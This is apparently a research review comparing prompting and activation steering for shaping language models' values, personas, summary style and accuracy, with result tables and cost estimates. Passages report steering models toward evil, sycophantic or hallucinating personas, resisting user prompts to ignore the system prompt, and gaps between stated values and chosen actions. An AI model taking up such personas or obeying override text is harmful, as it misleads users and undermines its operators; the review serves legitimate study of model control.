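Prompts and steering vectors can both make a model's advice reflect a particular person's values. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, combining the two works better than using either alone but also makes the advice less logical. On Qwen3 8B, adding vectors to a good prompt barely helps. Most of these tests measure the values expressed in a reply, which may differ from the values that guide a model's choices.

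### Picking two values for each request

Poole and Jahanbakhsh built their 1,501 scenarios around decisions in which two values conflict. In one, a documentary maker has been offered a funded six-month residency, but three older neighbors rely on them for medication deliveries and a sister with newborn twins needs help at night. A language model wrote each scenario from a pair of values in different parts of Schwartz's circle. Other models then checked that both sides were defensible and that the wording didn't favor either.

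The user profiles come from a nationally representative US survey in which 959 people completed the 57-item questionnaire. Many had similar priorities, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh kept 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each of the nineteen values.

Few of a person's values matter to any one request. For each scenario, a language model gives every value a relevance score r of 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying this by the person's own score for the value, u, gives

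s = u × r

The two values with the highest s become the targets. The numbers below are invented but fit the profile that Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired with the residency scenario.

| Value | Profile score u | Relevance r | Product s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over resources | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Achievement | 1.4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Self-direction | 1.2 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Caring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Societal security | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |

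Power over resources is this person's highest value, but it is only partly relevant to the residency, so the targets are achievement and self-direction. The prompt names and defines both. It also lists up to two relevant values with negative scores as lower priorities. In this case, the only one is societal security.

Steering targets the same two values. Each value's vector comes from about 137 pairs of short replies. In each pair, only one reply strongly expresses the value. The researchers add one vector at layers 15 to 20 and the other at layers 16 to 21, both at a strength of 1. For comparison, they fine-tune a LoRA adapter for each value on longer versions of the same pairs.

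### Alignment with the user and quality of reasoning

GPT-4o mini rates how strongly each reply expresses every value, from 1 to 6. The main score is the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, counting only values relevant to the scenario. GPT-4o separately scores logic from 1 to 5, based on whether the reasons in the reply support its recommendation. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 132 scenarios that the researchers had held back:

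| Condition | Correlation with profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 3.995 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.953 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.637 |
| Steering alone | 0.336 | 3.460 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.811 |
| Adapters alone | 0.377 | 3.699 |
| Selected values and steering | 0.478 | 3.163 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.522 | 3.410 |

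Adding steering to the prompt raised the correlation by 0.106 but lowered the logic score by about 0.65. Adding adapters instead gave better results on both measures, so an operator who can train adapters has little reason to use these steering vectors.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that selecting relevant values works better than giving the model the whole profile. Much of that advantage seems to come from the prompt's list of lower priorities. In a smaller run, removing that list lowered the correlation for the selected-values prompt from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as for the full profile.

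The full prompt had more information than the steering vectors, which push toward the two targets but not away from the user's lower priorities. When the prompt contained only the targets, it scored below steering alone (0.295 against 0.336), though its replies were more logical (3.875 against 3.460).

The case for steering is weaker on Qwen3 8B. Adding steering to the selected-values prompt raised Qwen's score only from 0.541 to 0.543 and lowered its logic score from 3.488 to 2.744. The researchers tuned steering less thoroughly for Qwen, and they also suggest that steering helps it less because it already follows explicit instructions well. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model that they could only prompt, scored 0.064 without personalization, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with selected values.

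### Users who value power and achievement

Advice matched some users much better than others. The table groups users by their highest value and gives the correlation for Llama.

| Highest value | No personalization | Selected values in the prompt | Steering alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: dominance | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Power: resources | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
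| Tradition | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Universalism: nature | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that default training is responsible. Developers train chat models to be cautious and considerate, which makes it easier for the models to express care for others than to recommend pursuing status or money. In the residency example, the unpersonalized model advised staying home, while every version that used the person's values favored leaving.

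The starting scores support this explanation better than the gains do. Prompting and steering together raised the correlation by 0.38 for users who most value dominance and by 0.45 for those who most value resources, compared with 0.33 for those who most value nature. Users who value power therefore ended with low scores mainly because they started with the lowest. For achievement, by contrast, the gain was also among the smallest, at 0.30.

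### What human readers noticed

In one check, 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values, using the same six-point scale as GPT-4o mini. Prompting with the targeted values raised their average rating by only 0.19, from 4.44, and hardly changed the ratings of other values. A small shift can still change a ranking considerably when several values have similar ratings, which may be why the correlation improved more noticeably. The people's ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with GPT-4o mini's.

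In another check, 52 people scored the logic of replies.

| Condition | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| Selected values and adapters | 3.88 | 3.41 |

People lowered their scores for the adapters much less than GPT-4o did. Poole and Jahanbakhsh take this as evidence that GPT-4o partly penalizes the values in a reply, despite instructions not to. They also point out that, with prompting alone, GPT-4o gave lower logic scores to replies promoting personal values such as achievement (3.68) than to those promoting social values (3.86). That difference is weaker evidence, because a model may also reason less well when it argues against its usual advice.

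Neither check included steered replies, so there are no human ratings to compare with the largest drop in logic. At least some of the drop looks real. In the residency example, the reply produced with both prompting and steering recommends going but warns that going could mean limiting oneself to local stories, which is the drawback of staying in the scenario.

### Steering only when a value is relevant

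In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce ConVA, a method that steers toward one value at a time and adjusts the strength for each activation. It starts with 100 pairs of short texts per value. When they simply asked GPT-4o for texts supporting and opposing security, the supporting texts were often about digital or financial security, so a vector built from them could have encoded those topics. To avoid this, they had GPT-4o write the supporting texts and then rewrite each one to oppose the value, keeping the situation and sentence structure as similar as possible. The two sides then shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, up from 3.

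At each layer, a linear classifier learns to distinguish the two kinds of text. It turns an activation h into log-odds w·h + b that the value is present, and w scaled to length one becomes the value vector. ConVA then adds just enough of this vector for the classifier to reach a chosen probability P₀:

strength = [log-odds of P₀ − (w·h + b)] / |w|

For power in Llama 2 7B Chat, P₀ is 0.92, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.44. If an activation has log-odds of −0.56 and w has a length of 2, the strength is (2.44 + 0.56)/2 = 1.5. An activation with log-odds of 3 is above the threshold, so ConVA does not change it.

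Before any steering, a separate classifier, called the gate, checks the user's message and turns steering on only if the message is sufficiently relevant to the target value. Jin and colleagues tested the gate on four subjects from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, including astronomy and global facts. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 47.6% of the questions correctly without steering, 45.5% with gated steering, and 27.2% with ungated steering, which is only slightly better than guessing among four options.

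To test control, they had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of Schwartz's ten values and checked the questions by hand. One asks whether Sarah should spend her bonus on a luxurious vacation or save it for her child's education. Three people then judged a sample of replies from Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Method | Replies that favored the value | Fluent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 30–43% | 99–100% |
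| Difference in means | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

GPT-4o's judgments matched the majority judgment of the three people on 94% of the replies. ConVA also scored higher than the alternatives for most values on newer models, including Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

These results are much better for steering than Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, and the prompts probably explain part of the difference. Jin and colleagues told the model that it has "a high level of hedonism", defined hedonism and asked the question, but didn't ask for a recommendation. Llama 2 often responds to such questions with a balanced list of pros and cons, which doesn't count as favoring the value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told the model to take a clear side in every condition, even without personalization. A stronger prompt might have greatly reduced ConVA's advantage.

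When Jin and colleagues first told Llama 2 to play someone who violates the target value, ConVA still worked about as well as it did without that instruction. Better-worded prompts wouldn't necessarily remove this advantage. The power value was again hard to control, both for ConVA and the methods they compared it with.

### Naming a value in the prompt

*Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (Abbo and Belpaeme, 2025) used prompts alone and found large effects from a single sentence. Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored continued 1,000 everyday dialogues. The baseline prompt asked for a short response, and the value prompt asked for one that "aligns with the value" and named the value. A classifier checked whether the value was present at the end of each dialogue before and after the model replied.

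Their score gives credit for adding or keeping a value and subtracts for losing it or never expressing it:

score = added + kept − lost − ½ × never present

For self-direction, the baseline prompt added the value in 175 dialogues, kept it in 192, lost it in 118 and left it absent in 515. Absences count at half weight, so the score is 175 + 192 − 118 − 257.5 = −8.5, which becomes 0.39 after rescaling between the worst and best possible results. The value prompt raised the rescaled score to 0.85. The average score across all ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83.

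| Value | Dialogues with the value, baseline prompt | Dialogues with the value, value prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 367 | 842 |
| Achievement | 535 | 925 |
| Power | 616 | 856 |
| Conformity | 412 | 514 |

Power and achievement were easy to add, and conformity was the hardest. The model's developers had left out training on moral restrictions, so this result fits the idea that default training makes power harder to express in ordinary chat models. But the support is weak, because Abbo and Belpaeme tested no ordinary chat model for comparison and their classifier was not very accurate. On labeled data, its F1 score averaged 0.66 out of 1 and was 0.54 for power. The classifier might also detect a value in a reply that only repeats the value's name.

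### Several workplace values at once

Companies often want a model to follow several values in the same reply. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 800 workplace scenarios and a list of 21 organizational values, such as innovation and confidentiality. A reply counted as successful only if Qwen 2.5 32B judged that it complied with every value relevant to the scenario. The table gives the percentage of successful replies.

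| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Steering | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Prompt listing the relevant values | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| Both | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

Combining prompting and steering scored highest on all three models, as it did for personal values in Llama. However, the improvement over prompting alone was not statistically significant on Qwen (p = 0.108) or Mistral (p = 0.054). The improvement was much larger on Phi, partly because the prompt alone slightly reduced compliance. It also depended on steering at layer 16 and disappeared at layer 27, even though a classifier could detect compliance best there.

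Mittal and colleagues built vectors from replies that either followed all of a scenario's values or violated all of them. The resulting vectors for different values were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94. These vectors mostly captured general compliance, much like the common direction that Han and colleagues found in prompted value vectors.

To separate the values, Mittal and colleagues compared replies to two prompts, one listing all the relevant values and one omitting a single value. They kept a pair of replies only if the model followed the omitted value under the full list but not under the shorter one, and still complied with at least half of the others. The resulting vectors overlapped much less, but they didn't control values separately. In a small test on Qwen and Mistral, steering toward a value lowered compliance with it on average. On Phi, compliance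 with the target value rose, but compliance with other values changed by more than twice as much.

Some effect on related values is expected. Abootorabi and colleagues found that the best vectors raise compatible values along with the target. A fall in the target value is a more serious problem. The vectors in the table may therefore work mainly by making the model more compliant overall, which is useful to a company that wants the model to follow every rule but not to one that wants to change a single priority. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's vectors must have been more specific, because their users had very different profiles and making every reply more compliant in the same way could not have matched the advice to each user.

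### From expressed values to choices

A model can recommend generosity but act differently when it has to make a decision itself. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses terms from economics to distinguish a model's stated preferences, the principles it gives in response to general questions, from its revealed preferences, the patterns in its decisions in specific situations. Schwartz's questionnaire measures stated preferences. Advice about a detailed dilemma is closer to a revealed preference, although the model doesn't have to act on the advice.

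*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial differences between the values six models stated and the actions they chose. For example, in a question about health in Nigeria, a model disagreed with social power as a value, then chose the action that expressed it. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios and found that models still wrote dialogue that conflicted with their stated values after reasoning explicitly about those values. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

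The gap between the values a model states and the values it favors in dilemmas depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons and once from choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose a value in every abstract comparison, the two rankings correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends", and the researchers discarded those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Part of the apparent gap therefore came from forcing the model to choose between values when its preference was very weak.

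Prompts don't always change these choices. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, but this rarely made its choices match the ranking better, and in Claude models it made them match worse. They cite earlier work in which a similar prompt improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. This is a reason to select a few relevant values, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh do.

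How the prompt presents a value matters too. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models were better at picking the option that matched a value than at answering as a person who strongly held it. The average drop was largest for Gemini, at 3.9%, and reached 6.6% for the value of achievement. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found a sharper contrast, with persona prompts clearly changing how models described their own personalities but having little consistent effect on their behavior in tasks.

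There is also evidence that prompts can change a model's actions. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), models that operated websites were more likely to act in line with a value when the prompt stated it. Before choosing an option on the page, they often explained how it served the value. These tasks give a model many chances to refer back to the prompt, which may make the value easier to apply.

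Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, score the actions of AI agents in 4,335 tasks with a hidden conflict between values. They found that GPT-5.4 and three other models had different priorities as agents than when answering multiple-choice versions of the same items. They also tried to make three agents follow a new order of five moral values, including care, fairness and loyalty. With an ordinary prompt, the agents put an average of 1.3 values in exactly the right place, barely better than the average of one expected from a random order. However, the researchers had chosen target orders far from each agent's usual one.

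Putting the order into a skill, a package of instructions that an agent program loads, raised the average to 3.7. With a skill in the Codex agent program, GPT-5.4 matched the whole target order. The comparison gives skills an advantage, because Dong and colleagues report the best of several agent programs for each model but tested the ordinary prompt in only one. Like ordinary prompts, skills work through text, so the result suggests that where and how an agent receives its instructions can matter as much as their content.

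The evidence on whether steering changes a model's choices is more limited, and it is mixed. Han and colleagues' power vectors affected what Qwen 2.5 7B did in text-based games, but the skeptic vector in the John Locke example changed Gemma 2 27B's wording but not its choices.

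## What each method costs in fluency, accuracy and computing

Adding a vector takes almost no computing, but steering strongly at every token can make a model much less fluent and accurate. Prompting usually does less damage, but it can also lower accuracy, and the model has to process the extra text. Researchers have reduced the damage from steering by changing fewer tokens or fewer parts of the model, though this sometimes weakens control.

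### How strong steering damages text

A vector added at a fixed strength moves every activation by the same amount, even where the model already shows the behavior. Suppose a model's activations normally lie between −2 and 4 along a direction for cheerfulness. Adding 3 moves one token's activation from −1 to 2, which is still in the normal range, but moves another's from 3.5 to 6.5, which is above it. The later layers were not trained on such values, so the text the model generates next may be poor.

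The vector can also contain accidental differences between the examples used to compute it, as *LocUS* (2026) points out. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspect that steering the residual stream makes this worse. The residual stream also carries information about facts, places and times, and a vector computed there can pick up some of it.

Errors then feed back into generation because the model continues from its own text. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) steered SmolLM3 3B toward the concept of carrots, and the model repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Each repetition makes another more likely, while the steering vector keeps pushing toward the same word.

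Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas, including an evil one, a humorous one and a helpless "loser". The models became incoherent at smaller steering strengths when steered toward a persona than when steered away from it. They rarely write like these personas by default, so steering toward one probably pushes them outside their normal range sooner.

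### Measures that miss the damage

Many steering studies check fluency with perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Lower perplexity is supposed to mean better text, but repetitive text is very easy to predict. Macocco and colleagues give two examples:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

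In one study, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with an LLM judge's fluency scores across 48 combinations of model and method, while the share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81. This second measure worked because the damaged texts in the study were mostly repetitive, so it may miss subtler problems.

Exam scores may not show the damage either. In Izawa and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made written replies incoherent. They steered only the response, so the models processed each question normally, and a multiple-choice answer is too short to become repetitive. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths.

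### Comparing methods at equal quality

A method can look better only because researchers applied it more strongly. One solution is to test each method at many strengths and plot control against quality. Another is to hold either control or quality fixed and compare the other. For example, Heyman and Vandeputte compared trait scores at equal coherence, while Zhu and Zhu chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy.

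The choice of cutoff can decide the winner. Suppose two methods give these invented scores:

| Strength | Method A: trait | Method A: coherence | Method B: trait | Method B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 95 | 40 | 95 |
| Medium | 60 | 88 | 50 | 85 |
| High | 80 | 70 | 90 | 60 |

If coherence must be at least 90, method B has the higher trait score, 40 to 30, but if 86 is enough, method A leads 60 to 40. To avoid relying on one cutoff, Izawa and colleagues average the best available trait score over a range of coherence cutoffs, starting at 80. Between 80 and 95, method A averages 46 and method B about 43.

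### Steering base and chat models

Macocco and colleagues compared prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three steering methods on Qwen3 0.6B, 8B and 14B and SmolLM3 3B. They tested both the base version of each model and the version trained to follow instructions. They gave the models general requests such as "Tell a story" and used each method to try to bring one of 60 concepts, such as golf or carrots, into the answers.

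In the base models, steering methods that introduced the concept into the text made it much less fluent and less relevant to the request. Prompting and fine-tuning did better on the concept and on fluency. In the instruction-tuned models, steering barely raised the concept score, and most replies were indistinguishable from unsteered ones.

Many studies have steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with Macocco and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering. In their experiments, the steered replies stayed fluent and hardly changed, so the vectors may have been too weak for the instruction-tuned models. The researchers recommend tuning the settings for each model and goal.

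The ranking reversed when the goal was to remove a behavior. With prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than an instruction to be polite or harmless. The instruction may have worked less well because it had to compete with the provocation in the text. The RePS vectors had a similar advantage when users told a model to ignore its system prompt.

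### Summaries of chats, news and scientific papers

*Beyond Multiple Choice* measures both control and quality in a practical task, summarization. Thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarized messenger chats, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers tried to control the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability.

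For sentiment, toxicity and readability, the researchers computed steering vectors as a difference in means from 100 pairs of texts. For each of the 50 topics, they built a vector by contrasting the topic's description with the other 49. For prompting, they added a short phrase, such as "using simple and easy to understand language", to the request for a summary. They measured the quality of the text by itself using perplexity and the share of distinct word pairs, and used two other measures to compare its wording and meaning with a human-written summary.

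The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B on news articles. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and reading level is the US school grade needed to understand the summary. A negative strength steers toward negative sentiment, complex language or less of the topic.

| | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
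| Topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading level | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The researchers conclude that steering gives stronger control than prompting in small models and about equal control in larger ones. But in this model, steering clearly outperformed prompting on topic and sentiment only at strength 2. At strength 1, steering raised sentiment by 0.28 from the neutral level, less than the prompt's 0.35. Prompting was also better at making the language more complex.

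By strength 2, quality has usually started to suffer. GPT-5 mini scored 250 summaries at each strength, from 0 to 1:

| Strength of readability steering | Faithful to the source | Fluent | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
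| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

A steering strength of 0.5 made the summaries about as simple as they would get, with almost no loss of quality. Raising it to 2 halved the fluency score and made the summaries less simple.

As steering strength increased, the models' summaries first included invented facts that suited the vector, then repeated words associated with it. Without steering, Llama 3.2 1B wrote that people had criticized the airline Finnair on social media after a plane crash in Ukraine. With a positive-sentiment vector at strength 1.5, it wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Invented facts were more common with sentiment than with readability, probably because making news more cheerful requires changing the events, not just the wording.

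Toxicity was the hardest property to add. The toxicity vector had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B below strength 2, and above that the model mostly produced loops of toxic words. Strong steering generally degraded larger models less.

Prompting hardly affected quality, and asking for simple language even brought the summaries slightly closer to the human-written ones. When combined with a prompt, weaker steering was enough to get the same effect. In Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a prompt moved average sentiment to about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At the same strength, the combination reduced quality more than steering alone, so the benefit depends on lowering the strength.

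### Skipping tokens that already show the behavior

If steering does harm by pushing tokens that don't need it, one remedy is to skip those tokens. The summarization researchers tried this on Gemma 3 4B. They measured how far each new token's activation lay along the line from the average activation for the negative examples to the average for the positive ones, and steered only tokens that fell short of the positive average.

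In the earlier two-number example of a difference in means, the averages were (1, 2) and (4, 2). An activation of (2, 2) is a third of the way from the first average to the second, so this method would steer it. An activation of (4.5, 2) is already past the positive average, so the method would leave it unchanged.

Skipping tokens reduced the damage but also weakened control. On the study's averaged measures, the quality loss from readability steering shrank by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the kind of text, while the effect on readability shrank by 0.18 to 0.41. The researchers compared the method with ordinary steering at strength 1, and lowering that strength would also have reduced both. The results therefore don't establish that skipping tokens balances quality and control better than weaker steering does.

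Jin and colleagues' gate, which protected exam accuracy in Llama 2 7B Chat, makes a similar decision for each message instead of each token.

### Steering a few attention heads

Izawa and colleagues tried to avoid the unrelated information in the residual stream by steering only the attention heads that produce a persona. They first compared persona vectors from different layers and found that the direction changed sharply after the attention step in layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, then stayed nearly constant. In each of these layers, the same three heads contributed strongly to the vector for all six personas.

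To check that the heads mattered, the researchers prompted Qwen to adopt a persona while setting the outputs of the most important heads to zero. Trait scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed about the same. Switching off random heads did not cause a similar drop in trait scores.

They then compared five places to steer, both when adding a vector to bring out a persona under a neutral prompt and when subtracting it to suppress a persona the prompt asked for. Averaged over coherence levels of 80 and above, steering the three heads gave the best control in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama involved bringing out evil, sycophantic or hallucinating behavior, where steering the residual stream just after the attention step worked best.

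Steering the heads usually preserved accuracy better than steering the residual stream, but with the harmful personas, residual-stream steering sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. Harmful behavior probably depends on more of the model than three heads that mainly affect style.

*IDEEA* (2026) gives another reason to choose heads carefully. A simple classifier can detect a concept from some heads' outputs, but from many others it does little better than guessing. A vector computed from these uninformative heads is mostly noise, so adding it makes the model less useful without producing the intended behavior. Choosing heads may be harder in larger models, since Izawa and colleagues found important heads spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B-A3B.

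### Steering only the start of a reply

Prompting influences a whole reply without directly changing any activations after the prompt ends. Zhu and Zhu tested whether prefix steering could also influence a whole reply by changing activations at only the last prompt token, or at that token and the next four.

In one example, a user asked how to adapt a published method to make isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid. The researchers steered only the last prompt token toward safety, and the model wrote "Sorry" and then refused. It generated the rest of the reply without steering, but it was continuing from an apology.

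They tested Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B on five tasks. Three tasks applied to the whole reply, which had to refuse a harmful request, express positive sentiment or be polite. The other two required the model to put its final answer to a math problem either in a box or in plain text. They measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and on the math problems for the other two.

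COAST is an alternative to ordinary addition that turns an activation toward the steering vector without changing the activation's length. In tests of both methods, steering only one to five tokens often kept most of the control gained by steering every token and preserved more accuracy. On OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer added a little control but reduced accuracy further. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one, but with some loss of accuracy.

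Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers. Asking for a box fits this tendency, but asking for plain text works against it. Steering would then be most useful where an instruction conflicts with what the model normally does, as it was when prompts tried to provoke toxic text.

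The formatting tasks are also the best evidence that brief steering can have a lasting effect, because the model gives its final answer after working through the problem, often long after the steering has ended. The researchers don't know whether steering leaves a lasting change in the model's internal state or affects the answer only through the text it causes the model to write.

Gradually reducing the steering strength was not clearly better than prefix steering, which stops after a few tokens. Zhu and Zhu tested linear and exponential reductions on OLMo 3 7B, along with two methods that adjust the strength to the model's current state. Some gave more control than prefix steering, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

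The rule for choosing the steering strength is lenient, since it allows any setting that keeps at least 80% of the original accuracy. An operator who could accept a loss of only 2% might have to use a much weaker vector, which could change the ranking of methods.

### Accuracy with prompts and with vectors

Zhu and Zhu applied existing vectors to a few tokens, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains vectors to act on only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, not the reply. Training also sets the vectors' strength, so nobody has to search for it afterward.

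In a test with ten concepts on Gemma 2 9B, steering only four tokens gave a higher overall AxBench score than steering every prompt token (0.92 against 0.71). Steering every prompt token gave a higher concept score (1.41 against 1.14), but the replies were worse in other respects.

The researchers then measured accuracy on short versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Both kinds of vector come from preference training similar to RePS.

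| Model and test | Neither | Prompt | Vector at four prompt tokens | Vector at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU | 54.0 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 37.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 79.0 | 61.0 | 50.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 74.0 | 62.1 | 56.2 | 41.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 93.0 | 88.6 | 66.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, MMLU | 74.0 | 63.8 | 59.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, GSM8K | 97.0 | 93.4 | 79.2 | 6.9 |

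Steering every token left the models almost completely unable to solve the multi-step arithmetic problems, where one bad step can spoil the answer. Unlike Izawa and colleagues' persona vectors, these vectors also lowered MMLU scores sharply. They acted on the question as well as the answer, and the researchers had trained them to insert a topic into any reply.

On the Gemma models, the four-token vectors preserved more accuracy partly because they controlled the replies less. On the arithmetic problems, they scored 0.39 for control on Gemma 2 2B and 0.58 on Gemma 2 9B, while the vectors applied at every token scored 0.70 and 0.75. These prompts contain about 1,000 tokens, which may be too many for four steered tokens to influence reliably. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the four-token vectors also scored higher for control, at 1.08 compared with 0.90.

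Prompting had the highest accuracy of the three methods in every comparison and scored highest for control on the arithmetic problems. However, it lowered MMLU accuracy by about 12 points on Gemma 2 9B and 10 points on Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers suggest that control and accuracy conflict less in larger models. This was true for arithmetic, where the loss from prompting fell from 18 points to less than 4, but the loss on MMLU was smallest in the smallest model.

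These prompts told the models to bring an unrelated topic into their answers, so prompting for a persona or a value might do more or less damage. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's value prompts also lowered the logic scores of advice from Llama 3.1 8B, but steering did more damage than prompting on that model, both in their tests and in Bas and Novak's.

### Computing costs

A prompt costs computing because the model has to process every extra token. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* estimates the number of additions and multiplications per token in each layer as

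24n² + 4nT + 3HT

where n is the length of an activation, T is the number of tokens so far and H is the number of attention heads. The first term covers the MLP and the calculation of queries, keys and values, and the other two cover attention to earlier tokens. Adding a vector takes only n additions at one layer, provided that someone has already multiplied it by the steering strength.

In Llama 2 7B, n is 4,096, and there are 32 layers with 32 heads each. Processing one token takes about 13 billion operations, and adding a vector to it takes 4,096 more. Suppose a user sends a 20-token request and gets a 128-token reply, which takes about 1.9 trillion operations without any control. The extra cost of each method is then:

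| Method | Extra operations | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt | 1.3 trillion | 68% |
| Vector at every token | 606,000 | 0.00003% |
| Vector at four prompt tokens | 16,000 | Less than 0.000001% |

Steering only four tokens cuts the computation the vector adds by a factor of 37, but that computation was already negligible, so the reason to steer fewer tokens is the quality of the text.

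The percentage for prompting is large because the request is short. Almost all the extra computation happens when the model first reads the prompt, and each token of the reply then takes only about 0.4% more. If the user's message has 16,000 tokens, the added prompt accounts for less than 1% of the computation needed to read the input. An operator who starts every conversation with the same system prompt can also avoid most of the extra computation by storing and reusing the prompt's keys and values.

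The prompt still takes up memory and context. In Llama 2 7B, the keys and values for 100 tokens amount to about 26 million numbers. A many-shot prompt with 128 examples of 50 tokens each would add 6,400 tokens, 64 times as many as the prompt in the table.

Some steering methods lose their computing advantage by adjusting the steering strength during generation. One of the adaptive methods that Zhu and Zhu tested chooses the strength by comparing the model's predictions with and without steering, which requires extra runs of the model for every token. Checking how far an activation lies along a vector takes far less computing, only a few thousand operations.

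An operator also has to build and tune each vector before using it, a step that prompting mostly avoids. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that training a vector on Gemma 2 2B took between about 1.5 and 8 minutes, depending on the training objective. The paper's method removes the need to test 14 strengths for each vector, but finding good training settings can take up to 768 additional runs for each model and layer. If every run uses the same amount of computing, a full search of 768 runs saves computing only after about 55 vectors, so an operator who needs only a few would do better to test the strengths.

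## Whether the effects carry over to new inputs and tasks

A steering vector that works on average can still backfire on individual inputs, as happened about a third of the time in the most closely studied tests. Rewording a prompt can change its effect considerably. The effects of both prompts and steering fade in long conversations, and both methods can change behavior they were not meant to change. Researchers have compared the two directly over long conversations and on questions outside a role's usual field. The rest of the evidence comes from separate studies of each method, which used different models and tasks.

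### Reversed effects behind a positive average

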